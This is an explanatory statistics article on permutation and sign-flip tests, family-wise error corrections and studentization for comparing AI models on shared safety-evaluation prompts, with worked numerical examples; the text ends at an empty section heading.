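# Permutation tests for many hypotheses, and whether resampling items can validate AI evaluation suites

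## What goes wrong when many safety evaluations are run on the same items?

A safety evaluation gives an AI model a fixed set of prompts and counts how often the model gives a harmful response. Each prompt, question or task is an item, and a set of items together with its scoring rules is an evaluation suite. Developers and outside testers usually compare several models, or an old version with its successor, and they look separately at several hazards, such as help with fraud or encouragement of self-harm. Each extra comparison makes it more likely that at least one difference caused by chance in sampling will be mistaken for a real one.

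Statisticians call this the multiple testing problem, and permutation tests are one way they address it. A permutation test compares the observed result with the results obtained after shuffling labels that should not matter if there is no real effect.

### The data as a table

The data form a table in which each row is an item, each column is one model judged on one hazard, and each cell holds a score. The score is usually 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one, but is sometimes a grade on a longer scale.

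Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model differs in safety from the old one that it will replace. Both models answer the same 300 prompts, and a grader scores every response for five hazards. That makes 300 rows and ten columns. For two of the hazards, the first four rows might look like this:

| Prompt | Old model, fraud | New model, fraud | Old model, self-harm | New model, self-harm |
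|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tables from real evaluations have the same shape but more columns. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) gave six models the same 600 prompts and had an AI grader rate each response from 0 to 3 in four harm categories, which makes 24 columns. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, reports attack success rates for 12 models in 16 risk subcategories, which gives 192 rates and many more possible comparisons between them.

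Giving every model the same items makes comparisons more precise, because some prompts are hard for any model and comparing scores within each prompt cancels that shared difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the gain. If two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 across questions, pairing them by question halves the variance of the estimated difference. (The paper's worked example reports a reduction of one third, but its inputs give one half.) However, shared items can also correlate the results across hazards. One provocatively worded prompt can make both models fail on three hazards at once. The five hazard comparisons are therefore not independent, and a method that treats them as independent will misjudge the combined risk of error.

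### One hazard, worked by hand

For each hazard, the developer starts from the null hypothesis that the two models behave alike on it. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, calls a p-value valid if, under the null hypothesis, the chance that it is c or less is never more than c. An analyst who rejects the null hypothesis whenever a valid p-value is 0.05 or less will therefore reject a true one at most 5 percent of the time. This error is called a false rejection, false positive or type I error. An analyst who does not reject the null hypothesis makes no claim, so a large p-value does not show that the new model is as safe as the old one.

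In the fraud hazard, the new model alone fails 15 prompts, the old model alone fails 5, and the two models get the same score on the other 280. The new model's failure rate is 10/300, or 3.3 percentage points, higher.

If the models behave alike on fraud, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary within each prompt, and swapping them should not change the pattern of results. This assumes exchangeability, which means that the swap leaves the joint distribution of the scores unchanged. A swap has no effect on the 280 tied prompts. On each of the other 20, it turns a failure of the new model into a failure of the old one, or the reverse, so the difference between the scores changes sign. This is why the test is called a sign-flip test.

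Twenty prompts with two possible signs each give 2^20 = 1,048,576 arrangements, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. What remains is counting:

- In 21,700 arrangements the new model has 15 or more of the 20 failures.
- In another 21,700 the old model has 15 or more.
- The two-sided p-value is 43,400 / 1,048,576, or 0.041.

For 0/1 scores this is the exact McNemar test. *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* (Fay, 2020) derives it as a coin-tossing problem in which only the discordant pairs count, which here are the 20 prompts on which the models differ. The 280 ties affect the size of the difference in failure rates but not the p-value.

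*Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) traces permutation tests to Ronald Fisher and to Edwin Pitman, who supplied the first complete mathematical framework. In 1935 Fisher tried the sign-flip version on Charles Darwin's measurements of maize plants, where 15 pairs of plants gave 32,768 sign patterns, a laborious count at the time. With larger data sets even a computer cannot try every arrangement, so analysts draw perhaps a thousand at random and add the original one. The p-value is the share of these arrangements whose statistic is at least as extreme as the original's, so it can never be zero.

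With 0/1 data, an exact test's error rate can fall well below the nominal level because its p-value can take only certain values. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013) reports error rates for the exact test in 9,595 scenarios. The rate never exceeded the nominal 5 percent, but it was barely above 3 percent even with 100 pairs. The paper recommends a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. In the fraud example, the mid-p value is 0.027. The mid-p version does not guarantee an error rate of at most 5 percent, but it stayed within that limit in every scenario.

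### Permuting is not bootstrapping

A permutation keeps all 300 prompts, each exactly once, and reassigns the model labels within them. The bootstrap, the other common resampling method, leaves the labels alone and draws 300 prompts from the 300 *with replacement*, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. The spread of the recomputed differences estimates how much the result would vary with another draw of prompts from the same source. For fraud, this gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points around the observed difference of 3.3. The estimate only makes sense if the prompts represent a larger population, an assumption that Miller makes explicit. To use the bootstrap as a test, the analyst first has to remove the observed difference from the data. Hemerik explains that the error rate then approaches its nominal value only as the sample grows, whereas a permutation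 test can be exact at any sample size. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) also rates bootstrap tests as generally less accurate. However, the bootstrap can test whether two averages are equal without assuming that the whole distributions are.

### Five hazards, and the risk of at least one false rejection

A p-value of 0.041 on fraud is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer tested five hazards and would have reported a p-value that low on any of them.

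The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection in a stated set, or family, of hypotheses. If all m null hypotheses are true, the tests are independent, and each has a false rejection rate of exactly α, then the chance of no false rejection is (1 − α)^m and the FWER is

1 − (1 − α)^m.

With α = 0.05 and independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23 percent for five tests and 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, for ten. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for trials that measure several outcomes, gives a lower figure of 22 percent for ten independent outcomes because it counts only errors in the drug's favor, at 2.5 percent each.

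Positive correlation usually lowers the risk, because false alarms then tend to occur together. In the extreme case, ten tests that always agree amount to one test, and the FWER is 0.05. Evaluations on shared items fall between that case and independence. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs at the 5 percent level. At least one pair was falsely significant in 19.2 percent of 2,000 runs. Independence would have implied 26.5 percent, so the dependence helped, but the error rate was still far above 5 percent.

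Some current safety research does not correct for running many tests. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares three models in pairs on ten safety prompts, which makes 30 tests, and states that it applies no correction. Many of its differences have p-values below 10^-40 and would remain significant after any standard correction, but others could lose significance. On a prompt about a payroll deduction, for example, two of the models have rates of 4.1 and 9.3 percent, with a p-value of 0.016. If all 30 null hypotheses were true, one or two p-values below 0.05 would still be expected by chance.

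### Bonferroni and Holm

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which rejects only those of the m hypotheses with a p-value of α/m or less. For five hazards, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.01. Multiplying each p-value by five and keeping the old threshold is equivalent. The fraud result then becomes 5 × 0.041, or 0.21, and is no longer significant. The mid-p version gives 0.13, so the choice between the two tests does not matter here. With 20 discordant prompts, the difference would be significant if the new model failed on 17 and the old model on 3. A split of 16 to 4 gives an unadjusted p-value of 0.012, just above the 0.01 threshold.

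The proof is short. If N of the m null hypotheses are true, each of them has at most an α/m chance of being falsely rejected. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the FWER is at most Nα/m, which is at most α. This bound holds whatever the relationship between the tests, because the inequality holds however the events overlap. It also holds whichever null hypotheses are true, which statisticians call strong control. Weak control covers only the case in which *all* the null hypotheses are true, so it is not much use to someone who expects the new model to have changed on some hazards and wants to know which.

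The Holm procedure keeps the guarantee and rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects, sometimes more. It works through the p-values from the smallest up:

1. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger, stop and reject nothing.
2. Otherwise reject that hypothesis and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), then the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, and keep the rejections made up to that point.

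This is safe because, when the procedure reaches the first of the N true null hypotheses, it has made at most m − N rejections, all of them correct, so the threshold is at most α/N. The chance that any of the N true null hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most N × α/N = α. For five hazards, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The fraud p-value of 0.041 is below only the last threshold, so Holm would reject the fraud null hypothesis only after rejecting the other four.

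These corrections change conclusions in practice. Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 shared questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Of the 15 pairs, 5 differed significantly before correction and 3 after it, whether the correction was Bonferroni or Holm. Hu and colleagues applied exact McNemar tests with Holm's correction to their six models. The model grok-4 gave harmful responses more often than each of the other five, with adjusted p-values of 0.0046 or less. It also made matters worse than the prompt had in 9.7 percent of cases, compared with 7.8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, but that difference was not significant after correction (adjusted p = 0.099).

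A correction is reliable only if it counts every hypothesis tested, including those that go unreported. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, highlights the eight gaps between neighbors in a ranking of nine models but corrects for all 36 pairs, because the software tested them all. In its guidance, the FDA asks drug companies to name their outcomes and analyses before the trial for much the same reason. If the developer in the example had also tried three graders and reported the one with the most striking results, the family would contain 15 hypotheses instead of five.

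Bonferroni and Holm can reduce power, the chance of detecting a real difference, because the sum in the proof counts overlapping false alarms more than once. If the five hazard tests always agreed, Bonferroni would hold the FWER at 1 percent when the developer was willing to accept 5, and would miss real changes unnecessarily. With moderate dependence, the loss of power can be small. In the four-model simulation by Mandujano Reyes, Bonferroni brought the FWER to 4.2 percent, close to the intended 5. The loss may be larger for a hazard table, which can involve far more tests than that simulation, and graders may score several columns from the same response.

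Shuffling can recover some of the lost power if the developer swaps the two models' entire sets of five scores on a prompt, rather than one hazard at a time. This preserves the correlations between hazards in every shuffled table, so the shuffles show how large the biggest of the five differences tends to be by chance. The max-T procedure compares each hazard's statistic with the shuffled distribution of the largest one. The FDA guidance notes that the gain from such resampling methods grows with the correlation between outcomes. It also warns that their assumptions are hard to verify, and that false positives can exceed the limit if, for instance, the data have differently shaped distributions in the two groups. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven ways of handling p-values for AI evaluations, including no correction, Bonferroni, Holm and a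 permutation method of this kind.

The developer has two questions to settle. The first is whether two models that answer the same 300 prompts meet the conditions under which a permutation test holds the family-wise error rate at 5 percent. If they do, the second is whether a difference that remains significant after the correction validates the suite by showing that its prompts measure the hazards they are supposed to measure. It may not, because 300 requests for the same phishing email could yield a tiny p-value and leave most kinds of fraud untested.

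## Which swaps are legitimate when models answer the same items?

Swapping the labels "old" and "new" within a prompt is legitimate if the null hypothesis makes the swapped table exactly as probable as the observed one. A permutation test that uses only legitimate swaps keeps its false rejection rate at or below the chosen level at any sample size, so statisticians call it exact, though some reserve the word for tests whose rate equals that level. Whether a swap is legitimate depends on how the items and the models' answers came about, and equal failure rates are not always enough to make it so.

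### Why the error rate holds at any sample size

Let G be the set of allowed swap patterns. With 300 prompts, G has 2^300 members, because the developer can either swap the two models' scores on each prompt or leave them alone. Swapping tied scores changes nothing, so 2^20 patterns were enough for the fraud p-value after setting aside the 280 ties. The proof requires G to be a group, which means that G contains the pattern that swaps nothing, every pattern in G can be undone by a pattern in G, and applying two patterns in a row always gives another pattern in G. Swaps within prompts qualify, because a second swap undoes the first.

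1. Apply all M patterns in G to the observed table and collect the M resulting tables. Since G is a group, starting from any other table in the collection would give the same collection.
2. If the null hypothesis is true, swapping does not change the distribution of the data. Each of the M tables was therefore equally likely to be the one that the developer observed.
3. Give every table in the collection a p-value, namely the share of the M tables whose statistic is at least as large as its own. At most αM tables can have a p-value of α or less. To see why, take the table with the smallest statistic among them. All the others have a statistic at least as large, so if there were more than αM of them, the p-value of that table would exceed α.
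4. The observed table therefore has at most an α chance of being one of them. This is true of every possible collection, so it is true overall.

Hemerik and Goeman (2014) prove the result this way in *Exact testing with random permutations*, and also give a shorter proof. The argument does not depend on the number of prompts or the shape of the score distribution. The statistic can be anything the analyst fixes in advance, including the largest of five hazard differences.

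The group condition is easy to violate. Some researchers have used only "balanced" permutations, in which each new sample takes half its members from each original sample, because these seem to give the fairest comparison. But applying two balanced permutations in succession can produce an unbalanced one, so step 1 fails. Hemerik and Goeman repeat an earlier warning that such tests reject true hypotheses too often.

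With 0/1 scores, the error rate usually stays below α. For 20 discordant prompts, the p-value jumps from 0.041 for a 15–5 split to 0.115 for a 14–6 split, so a test at the 5 percent level has an actual error rate of 4.1 percent. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proposed making up the difference by sometimes rejecting at random. Under his rule, the developer would randomly reject the null hypothesis about 12 percent of the time after a 14–6 split, but few developers would want a safety verdict to depend on chance.

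### Random shuffles and the added 1

If the analyst draws B random patterns instead of listing them all, and b of them have a statistic at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the observed arrangement. Under the null hypothesis, the observed statistic and the B shuffled ones are exchangeable, so the observed one has at most a k/(B + 1) chance of being among the k largest.

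Leaving out the 1 is most dangerous when the evaluator also corrects for multiple testing. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 comparisons in which the null hypothesis is true, uses 99 shuffles for each, and applies Bonferroni with a threshold of 0.0005. In each comparison there is about a 1 percent chance that no shuffle reaches the observed statistic, which makes b/B zero. The evaluator should therefore expect about one false rejection, whereas the correction was supposed to allow 0.05 on average. With the 1 included, the smallest possible p-value from 99 shuffles is 0.01, and the evaluator needs at least 1,999 shuffles before any comparison can be significant.

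Cha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power*, recommend choosing the number of shuffles, B, so that (B + 1)α is a whole number, for instance 999 rather than 1,000 at the 5 percent level. The thousandth shuffle adds another chance for a shuffled statistic to exceed the observed one but does not raise the number of exceedances allowed for rejection, so power falls. By their bound, the loss is at most 0.3 percentage points. Following the rule takes no extra computation, but it will rarely change a conclusion.

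### Three designs

AI evaluators use the phrase "permutation test" for at least three kinds of shuffle, which rest on different assumptions.

| What the analyst shuffles | A question it can answer | What must hold under the null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The two models' scores within each item | Does the new model fail more often than the old one on the same prompts? | Swapping the two scores on any item leaves the joint distribution unchanged. |
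| Items between two independent sets | Does the new model fail more often on its prompts than the old model did on different ones? | All the scores in both sets are exchangeable, as they are when they come independently from one distribution. |
| Item labels, such as topic | Does one model fail more often on fraud prompts than on self-harm prompts? | The scores are exchangeable across topics, so nothing that affects them differs between topics. |

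**Swaps within an item** do not require the items to be alike, because no score moves from one prompt to another. One prompt may be a blunt request that both models refuse, and the next a subtle one that both comply with half the time. If the two scores on a prompt are exchangeable, swapping them turns their difference d into −d, so d and −d have the same distribution. Halkiewicz (2026), in *Exact Inference in Fixed-Effect Regressions with Concentrated Identifying Variation*, proves that this symmetry is enough for an exact sign-flip test, however skewed the scores are and however much their variance changes from one pair to the next.

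Flipping each prompt separately requires the differences to be independent across prompts, and they aren't when prompts come in groups with a common origin. *FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure software environments, therefore flips all the tasks in a related family together. Its 14 families give 2^14 = 16,384 patterns, few enough to try them all. Comparing Gemini-3.6-Flash with Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite gives a p-value of 24/16,384, or 0.0015.

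When the models answered different prompts, an analyst needs to shuffle scores between the two independent sets. The software library *evalci* offers this test for items that do not line up, including when developers have published only total accuracies. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) flips signs for most of its comparisons but shuffles group labels for model components that have no natural partners. Under the null hypothesis, any score could have come from either set, so the two sets of prompts must be equally difficult overall. Otherwise, the model given the harder set will look worse. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and Asymptotically Robust Permutation Tests*, show that the test is exact when the two distributions are identical. If only the means are equal, and both the variances and the sample sizes differ, the test can reject far too often.

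Using this design on shared items loses the benefit of pairing. Suppose both models fail on 30 of the 280 tied fraud prompts, so the new model has 45 failures in total and the old one has 35. If the developer pools the 600 scores and shuffles them freely, the p-value is about 0.28 instead of 0.041. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give a typical case in which a model is compared with a compressed version of itself. If both are right about half the time and disagree on 10 percent of the items, treating the two sets of answers as independent overstates the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2.

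Shuffling topic labels across items tests whether scores and topics are independent. *Cheap Permutation Testing* (Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey, 2025) treats such independence tests separately from two-sample tests, although both are exact under their own null hypotheses. The exchangeability assumption is hard to meet in a safety suite. If most of the fraud prompts are direct requests and most of the self-harm prompts are role-play, the failure rates may differ because of the format, and a small p-value will not show whether topic or format is responsible. Winkler and colleagues describe the same problem in brain imaging, where data from men and women are not exchangeable if age also affects the measurements.

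One remedy is to shuffle only within blocks of comparable items, such as role-play prompts. *PerfArena* (2026) ranks language models by the performance of the code they write. To test whether the programming language changes the ranking, it shuffles the language labels within each programming problem, so results on a hard problem never mix with results on an easy one. Its overall test of whether the models differ at all shuffles which model wrote which solution, again within cells. This extends the first design to more than two models and requires all of them to be interchangeable under the null hypothesis.

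### One hazard with 0/1 scores

A developer usually wants to know whether two models have equal failure rates, which is a weaker hypothesis than full exchangeability of the models. With 0/1 scores and independently drawn prompts, equal failure rates are enough to justify swapping the two models' scores within each prompt, as a short derivation shows.

On a randomly drawn prompt, the new model's score minus the old model's, d, is +1 with probability p₊, −1 with probability p₋, and otherwise 0. The difference in failure rates is the mean of d, which is p₊ − p₋. If the failure rates are equal, then p₊ = p₋, so d has the same distribution as −d. Because the prompts are independent draws, flipping the signs of any subset of the differences leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The proof above then applies, so the sign-flip test is exact.

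This is also why the sign-flip test equals the exact McNemar test. Given the number of prompts on which the models disagree, each disagreement goes against the new model with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the number that go against it follows the binomial distribution used in McNemar's test.

Published results agree with this derivation. Dutz and Zhang (2025), in *Limitations of randomization tests in finite samples*, note that a variable with the values −L, 0 and L has mean zero if and only if it is symmetric about zero, so sign flips give an exact test. Kübler and colleagues show that a compressed model is less accurate than the original if and only if, among the items that only one of them answers correctly, the original is expected to be right on more than half.

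The hypothesis is about the average over the population of prompts. The new model may be worse at refusing investment scams and better at refusing phishing, and the test remains exact as long as these differences cancel out across the prompts the developer could have drawn.

The choice between the exact and large-sample versions of McNemar's test can matter when a result is close to the significance threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two models that differ by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. The large-sample version gives a p-value of 0.049, and the exact version gives 0.054. With few disagreements between the models, an exact test may be unable to reject the null hypothesis at all. If the models disagree on five items and the same model is right each time, the two-sided p-value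 is 2/32, or 0.0625. Significance at the 5 percent level therefore requires at least six disagreements, regardless of the size of the suite.

For this reason, Kübler and colleagues advise removing items on which the two models are unlikely to disagree. They cut the sample from MMLU-Pro by almost half and kept most of the informative questions. The shortened test needs fewer questions to detect a change, but a model's accuracy on it no longer estimates its accuracy on the original benchmark.

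### Graded scores

The derivation fails if the scores have more than two grades. Suppose a grader rates harm from 0 to 3, and the new model is one grade milder than the old one on three quarters of the prompts and three grades worse on the rest. The mean difference is zero, since 3/4 × (−1) + 1/4 × 3 = 0, but the distribution of differences is far from symmetric. With six randomly drawn prompts, all six differences are −1 with probability (3/4)^6, or 18 percent. The sign-flip test then gives a two-sided p-value of 2/64, or 0.031, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the new model is safer on average. A test run at the 5 percent level therefore has a false rejection rate of about 18 percent.

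No other set of swaps solves the problem. Dutz and Zhang prove that no randomization test of a zero mean is exact if the differences can take more than four values. Even a three-grade scale allows five differences, from −2 to 2.

The error shrinks as the number of prompts grows. Hemerik, Goeman and Finos (2019), in *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions*, prove that the error rate approaches its nominal value, even for very skewed terms, if the terms are independent and have mean zero, and no small group of them dominates the total. *Asymptotic symmetry and group invariance for randomization* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for identically distributed observations. Prompts on which the models tie add nothing to the sum, so a suite of 300 prompts with eight nonzero differences is a small sample for this purpose.

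*Autorubric* (2026) relies on this large-sample result when it flips the signs of score differences between two research assistants, Gemini DeepResearch and OpenAI DeepResearch, on 65 questions. The p-value is 0.003 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.219 with Gemini 3 Flash. The test takes the scores as given, so it does not protect against a judge that grades one assistant's answers too generously.

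### Several hazards at once

With five hazards, each prompt has five differences, which form a vector d. Swapping the two models' full sets of scores on a prompt changes the sign of all five differences. If those two sets are exchangeable, d has the same distribution as −d, and the proof covers any statistic that combines the hazards.

Equal failure rates no longer guarantee this symmetry, even with 0/1 scores. Suppose that the prompts on which the models differ are of three equally common kinds:

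- the new model alone fails on both fraud and self-harm, so d = (1, 1);
- the old model alone fails on fraud, so d = (−1, 0);
- the old model alone fails on self-harm, so d = (0, −1).

For each hazard, +1 and −1 are equally likely, so the failure rates are equal. But (1, 1) occurs and (−1, −1) never does, so the vector is not symmetric. Suppose the developer tests the total number of failures over both hazards and finds six such prompts. The total difference on a prompt is +2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. All six differences have the same sign in about 9 percent of cases, and the test rejects in every such case.

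The p-values from the five separate McNemar tests remain valid at any sample size, because within any one hazard the flips are still independent and the differences are still symmetric. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections can use these p-values without further assumptions. Only a reference distribution that combines the hazards, such as the shuffled distribution of the largest difference, is no longer exact.

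In large samples, the joint test is still valid. This follows from comparing two covariance matrices, which hold the variance of each hazard's difference and the covariance of each pair. Let μ be the vector of true mean differences. For n independently drawn prompts, the sum of the difference vectors divided by √n has the covariance

E[dd′] − μμ′,

where dd′ is the matrix of products of the entries of d. In the flipped data, each vector carries a random sign. Products of signs from different prompts average to zero and every squared sign is 1, so the covariance over all the flips is the average of dᵢdᵢ′ across the n prompts. As n grows, this average approaches E[dd′]. If the failure rates are equal, then μ = 0 and the two matrices agree.

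By the central limit theorem, both the real and the flipped sums are approximately normal, and a normal distribution with mean zero is determined by its covariance matrix. The largest of the five differences therefore has nearly the same distribution in the flipped data as in the real data under the null hypothesis. The approximation requires enough disagreements on every hazard, so it may be poor if a hazard has only three or four.

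If the developer flipped the sign for each hazard separately, the signs for fraud and self-harm would be independent and their product would average to zero, so the shuffled data would lose every covariance between hazards.

The literature supports both halves of this result. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which combines human and automatic scores in a paired permutation test, explicitly assumes that the pair of differences is symmetric around its mean. *Nonparametric methods controlling the median of the false discovery proportion* (Hemerik, 2026) makes the same kind of assumption for the statistics of many hypotheses, and notes that it holds approximately when the statistics are jointly close to normal. The agreement between the matrices depends on the pairing. *Prepivoted Permutation Tests* (Fogarty, 2021) finds that the corresponding matrices for independent samples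 generally differ even when the means are equal.

### Sampled items and fixed lists

So far the prompts have been random draws from a larger population. Kotawala makes this assumption explicit and adds that without it, the gap on a given set of items is a fixed quantity that needs no hypothesis test. That is correct if each model always gives the same answer when a prompt is repeated. The new model's failure rate on the 300 fraud prompts is 3.3 percentage points higher, and the p-value of 0.041 is about other prompts the developer might have drawn from the same source. Experts often write safety prompts by hand, so it may be unclear what that source is.

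However, models can give different answers to the same prompt. Most services sample responses at random, and Kübler and colleagues point out that even with sampling off, rounding errors can change an answer, depending on the hardware and on which other requests the system is processing. A developer may then reasonably ask whether the new model's *expected* failure rate on exactly these 300 prompts is higher. All the uncertainty in that comparison comes from response noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt.

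Under the strict null hypothesis, both models are equally likely to fail on every prompt. If the answers are also independent, the two models' scores on each prompt are exchangeable, and the sign-flip test is exact wherever the prompts came from. Under the weaker null hypothesis, only the average failure rates over the list need to be equal, so the new model may be worse on some prompts and better on others.

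Under the weaker version, the test becomes conservative in large samples. The derivation again compares two variances. Let δᵢ be the expected difference on prompt i and τᵢ² the variance of that difference due to response noise. If the answers to different prompts are independent, the variance of the average difference over n prompts is

(τ₁² + … + τₙ²) / n².

The variance of the flipped average is computed from the squared differences. The expected square of the difference on item i is τᵢ² + δᵢ², where τᵢ² is the variance of that difference and δᵢ is its mean. The flipped average's variance therefore exceeds the observed average's by (δ₁² + … + δₙ²) / n² on average. The real differences δᵢ cancel in the observed average, but random flips keep them from cancelling, so the flipped averages spread too widely.

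Suppose that the new model fails with probability 0.6 and the old one with probability 0.2 on half of a long list of prompts, and that the probabilities are reversed on the other half. Each τᵢ² is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40, and each δᵢ² is 0.16. The flipped variance is therefore 1.4 times the true variance, and a test at the nominal 5 percent level rejects about 2 percent of the time. The developer will not get excess false alarms but will miss some real differences.

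With several hazards, δᵢ is a vector and the excess is a matrix, the average of δᵢδᵢ′ over the prompts. Adding this matrix cannot reduce the variance of any weighted sum of the hazards. A standard inequality for normal distributions then implies that the largest absolute difference is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold in the flipped data as in the real data, so the joint test is also conservative.

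These results fit the literature on sign-flipping. The theorem of Hemerik and colleagues requires every term to have a mean of zero, and that condition fails here. They also describe another case where flipped sums vary more than the real one, and the test is conservative there too. Fogarty mentions a parallel in experiments on a fixed set of subjects, where suitably transformed tests are exact if the treatment affects nobody and conservative in large samples if only its average effect is zero.

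Dividing the average difference by its usual standard error does not remove the problem, because the p-value stays the same. As Halkiewicz observes, flipping signs leaves the sum of the squared differences unchanged, so dividing the average by the square root of that sum does not change how the sign patterns rank. The t statistic ranks them the same way, because its absolute value rises with the absolute value of this ratio. To separate response noise from real differences between prompts, the developer would have to give each prompt to both models several times.

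## What do studentization and prepivoting repair?

Dividing the average difference between two models by its standard error doesn't change the p-value when both models answer the same prompts, but the test's validity can depend on this step when they answer different prompts.

Suppose experts graded the old model's responses to 400 prompts last year for harm, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer can pay them to grade the new model on only 100 new prompts from the same source. The old model's responses get a 0 half the time and a 2 the other half. The new model's get a 0 90% of the time and a 10 the other 10%. Both models average 1, so the null hypothesis of equal means is true. But the standard deviations are 1 for the old model and 3 for the new one, so the two distributions differ and the model labels are not exchangeable.

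### How shuffling swaps the variances

For independent samples of sizes n₁ and n₂ with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the difference between the two averages has the variance

s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂.

In the example, this is 1/400 + 9/100 = 0.0925. A shuffle deals all 500 grades at random into a group of 400 and a group of 100, which gives a different variance:

1. If the means are equal, the variance of the pooled grades is the weighted average (n₁s₁² + n₂s₂²)/N, where N = n₁ + n₂.
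2. Both shuffled groups come from this pool, so the variance of their difference is about the pooled variance times 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, which equals N/(n₁n₂).
3. N cancels, which leaves s₁²/n₂ + s₂²/n₁.

The formula now divides each variance by the other model's sample size. In the example, this gives 1/100 + 9/400 = 0.0325, so the shuffled differences have a standard deviation of 0.18, whereas the real difference has one of 0.30. The test at the 5 percent level rejects when the observed difference exceeds about 1.96 × 0.18 = 0.35. That is only 1.16 real standard deviations, and chance alone produces a difference that large about 25 percent of the time. Multiplying both sample sizes by ten would not help, because the ratio of the shuffled variance to the real one would stay the same. If the old model had the more variable grades instead, the same formulas would give a rejection rate of about 0.1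 percent, and the developer would miss many real differences.

The test can also lead the developer to the wrong conclusion about which model is safer. Chung and Romano note that if a test rejects often when the means are equal, it also rejects often when they are almost equal. If the new model were very slightly safer than the old one, the test would still reject about 25 percent of the time, and in roughly half of those cases the developer would conclude that the new model is more harmful.

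The two variance formulas agree if the two models have equal sample sizes or equal variances. A developer who can choose the sample sizes should therefore give both models the same number of prompts. The problem does not arise with a single 0/1 score, because the failure rate determines the whole distribution. Equal failure rates then mean equal distributions, so the permutation test is exact.

When two groups differ in spread, equal sample sizes protect a permutation test that compares averages but not one that compares medians, such as the median time an agent needs for a task. Fogarty simulated two normal distributions with the same median and standard deviations of 1 and 5. With 201 observations from each, a permutation test at the 5 percent level rejected equal medians in 23.0 percent of the data sets.

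### What studentization restores

Studentization divides the difference by its own estimated standard error and recomputes that standard error after every shuffle:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(ŝ₁²/n₁ + ŝ₂²/n₂),

where x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the averages and ŝ₁ and ŝ₂ the standard deviations in the two groups. In the real data, the denominator is about 0.30. After a shuffle, both groups have the pooled variance of 2.6, and the denominator falls to about 0.18. Each difference is thus measured against its own standard deviation, and in large samples both the real and the shuffled t follow the standard normal distribution.

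The choice of denominator matters. If the developer divided every shuffled difference by the same standard error, the ranking of the differences would stay the same, and so would the p-value. The pooled formula from the classic t-test also fails, because it gives a variance of 0.0325 for the real data as well.

Chung and Romano's 2013 theorem covers means, medians and any other estimator that behaves like an average in large samples. If the two parameters are equal, the error rate of the studentized permutation test approaches its nominal level as the samples grow, even when the distributions differ. If the distributions are identical, the test remains exact at any sample size, because the proof of exactness allows any statistic, including t. The theorem also implies that, in large samples, the test detects small differences as often as the ordinary large-sample test does.

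The sample size needed for studentization to work depends on the shape of the score distribution. Fogarty simulated two distributions with equal means that were skewed in opposite directions, with 30 percent of the observations in the more variable group. With 5,000 observations, the raw permutation test rejected 9.2 percent of the time and the studentized test 5.4 percent. With 100 observations, the studentized test still rejected 9.0 percent of the time. Dividing by the standard error corrects the statistic's spread but not its skewness, which fades only as the sample grows.

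### Several hazards: right spread, wrong correlations

A developer who checks several hazards at once needs the distribution of the largest t, which depends on the correlations between the hazards. Shuffling in effect divides each model's covariances by the other model's sample size, as it does with the variances. If c₁ and c₂ are the covariances between two hazards' scores in the two models, the real differences in mean score have covariance c₁/n₁ + c₂/n₂, and the shuffled ones have c₁/n₂ + c₂/n₁.

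This can spoil a joint test even when every score is 0 or 1. Suppose both models have the same failure rate on all five hazards. The old model is tested on 400 prompts, and on each one it fails on either all five hazards or none. The new model is tested on 100 prompts, and its failures are unrelated across hazards. If a single score has variance v, the difference between the models on each hazard has variance v/400 + v/100 = v/80, both in the real data and after shuffling. But the covariance between the differences on two hazards is v/400 in the real data and v/100 after shuffling, so their correlation is 0.2 in the real data and 0.8 after shuffling.

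Strongly correlated statistics tend to be large together, which makes their maximum smaller. In large samples, the largest of the five shuffled t statistics exceeds 2.37 about 5 percent of the time, while the largest real one does so about 8 percent of the time. Studentization cannot remove this error because all five standard deviations were already correct.

### Three or more models on the same items

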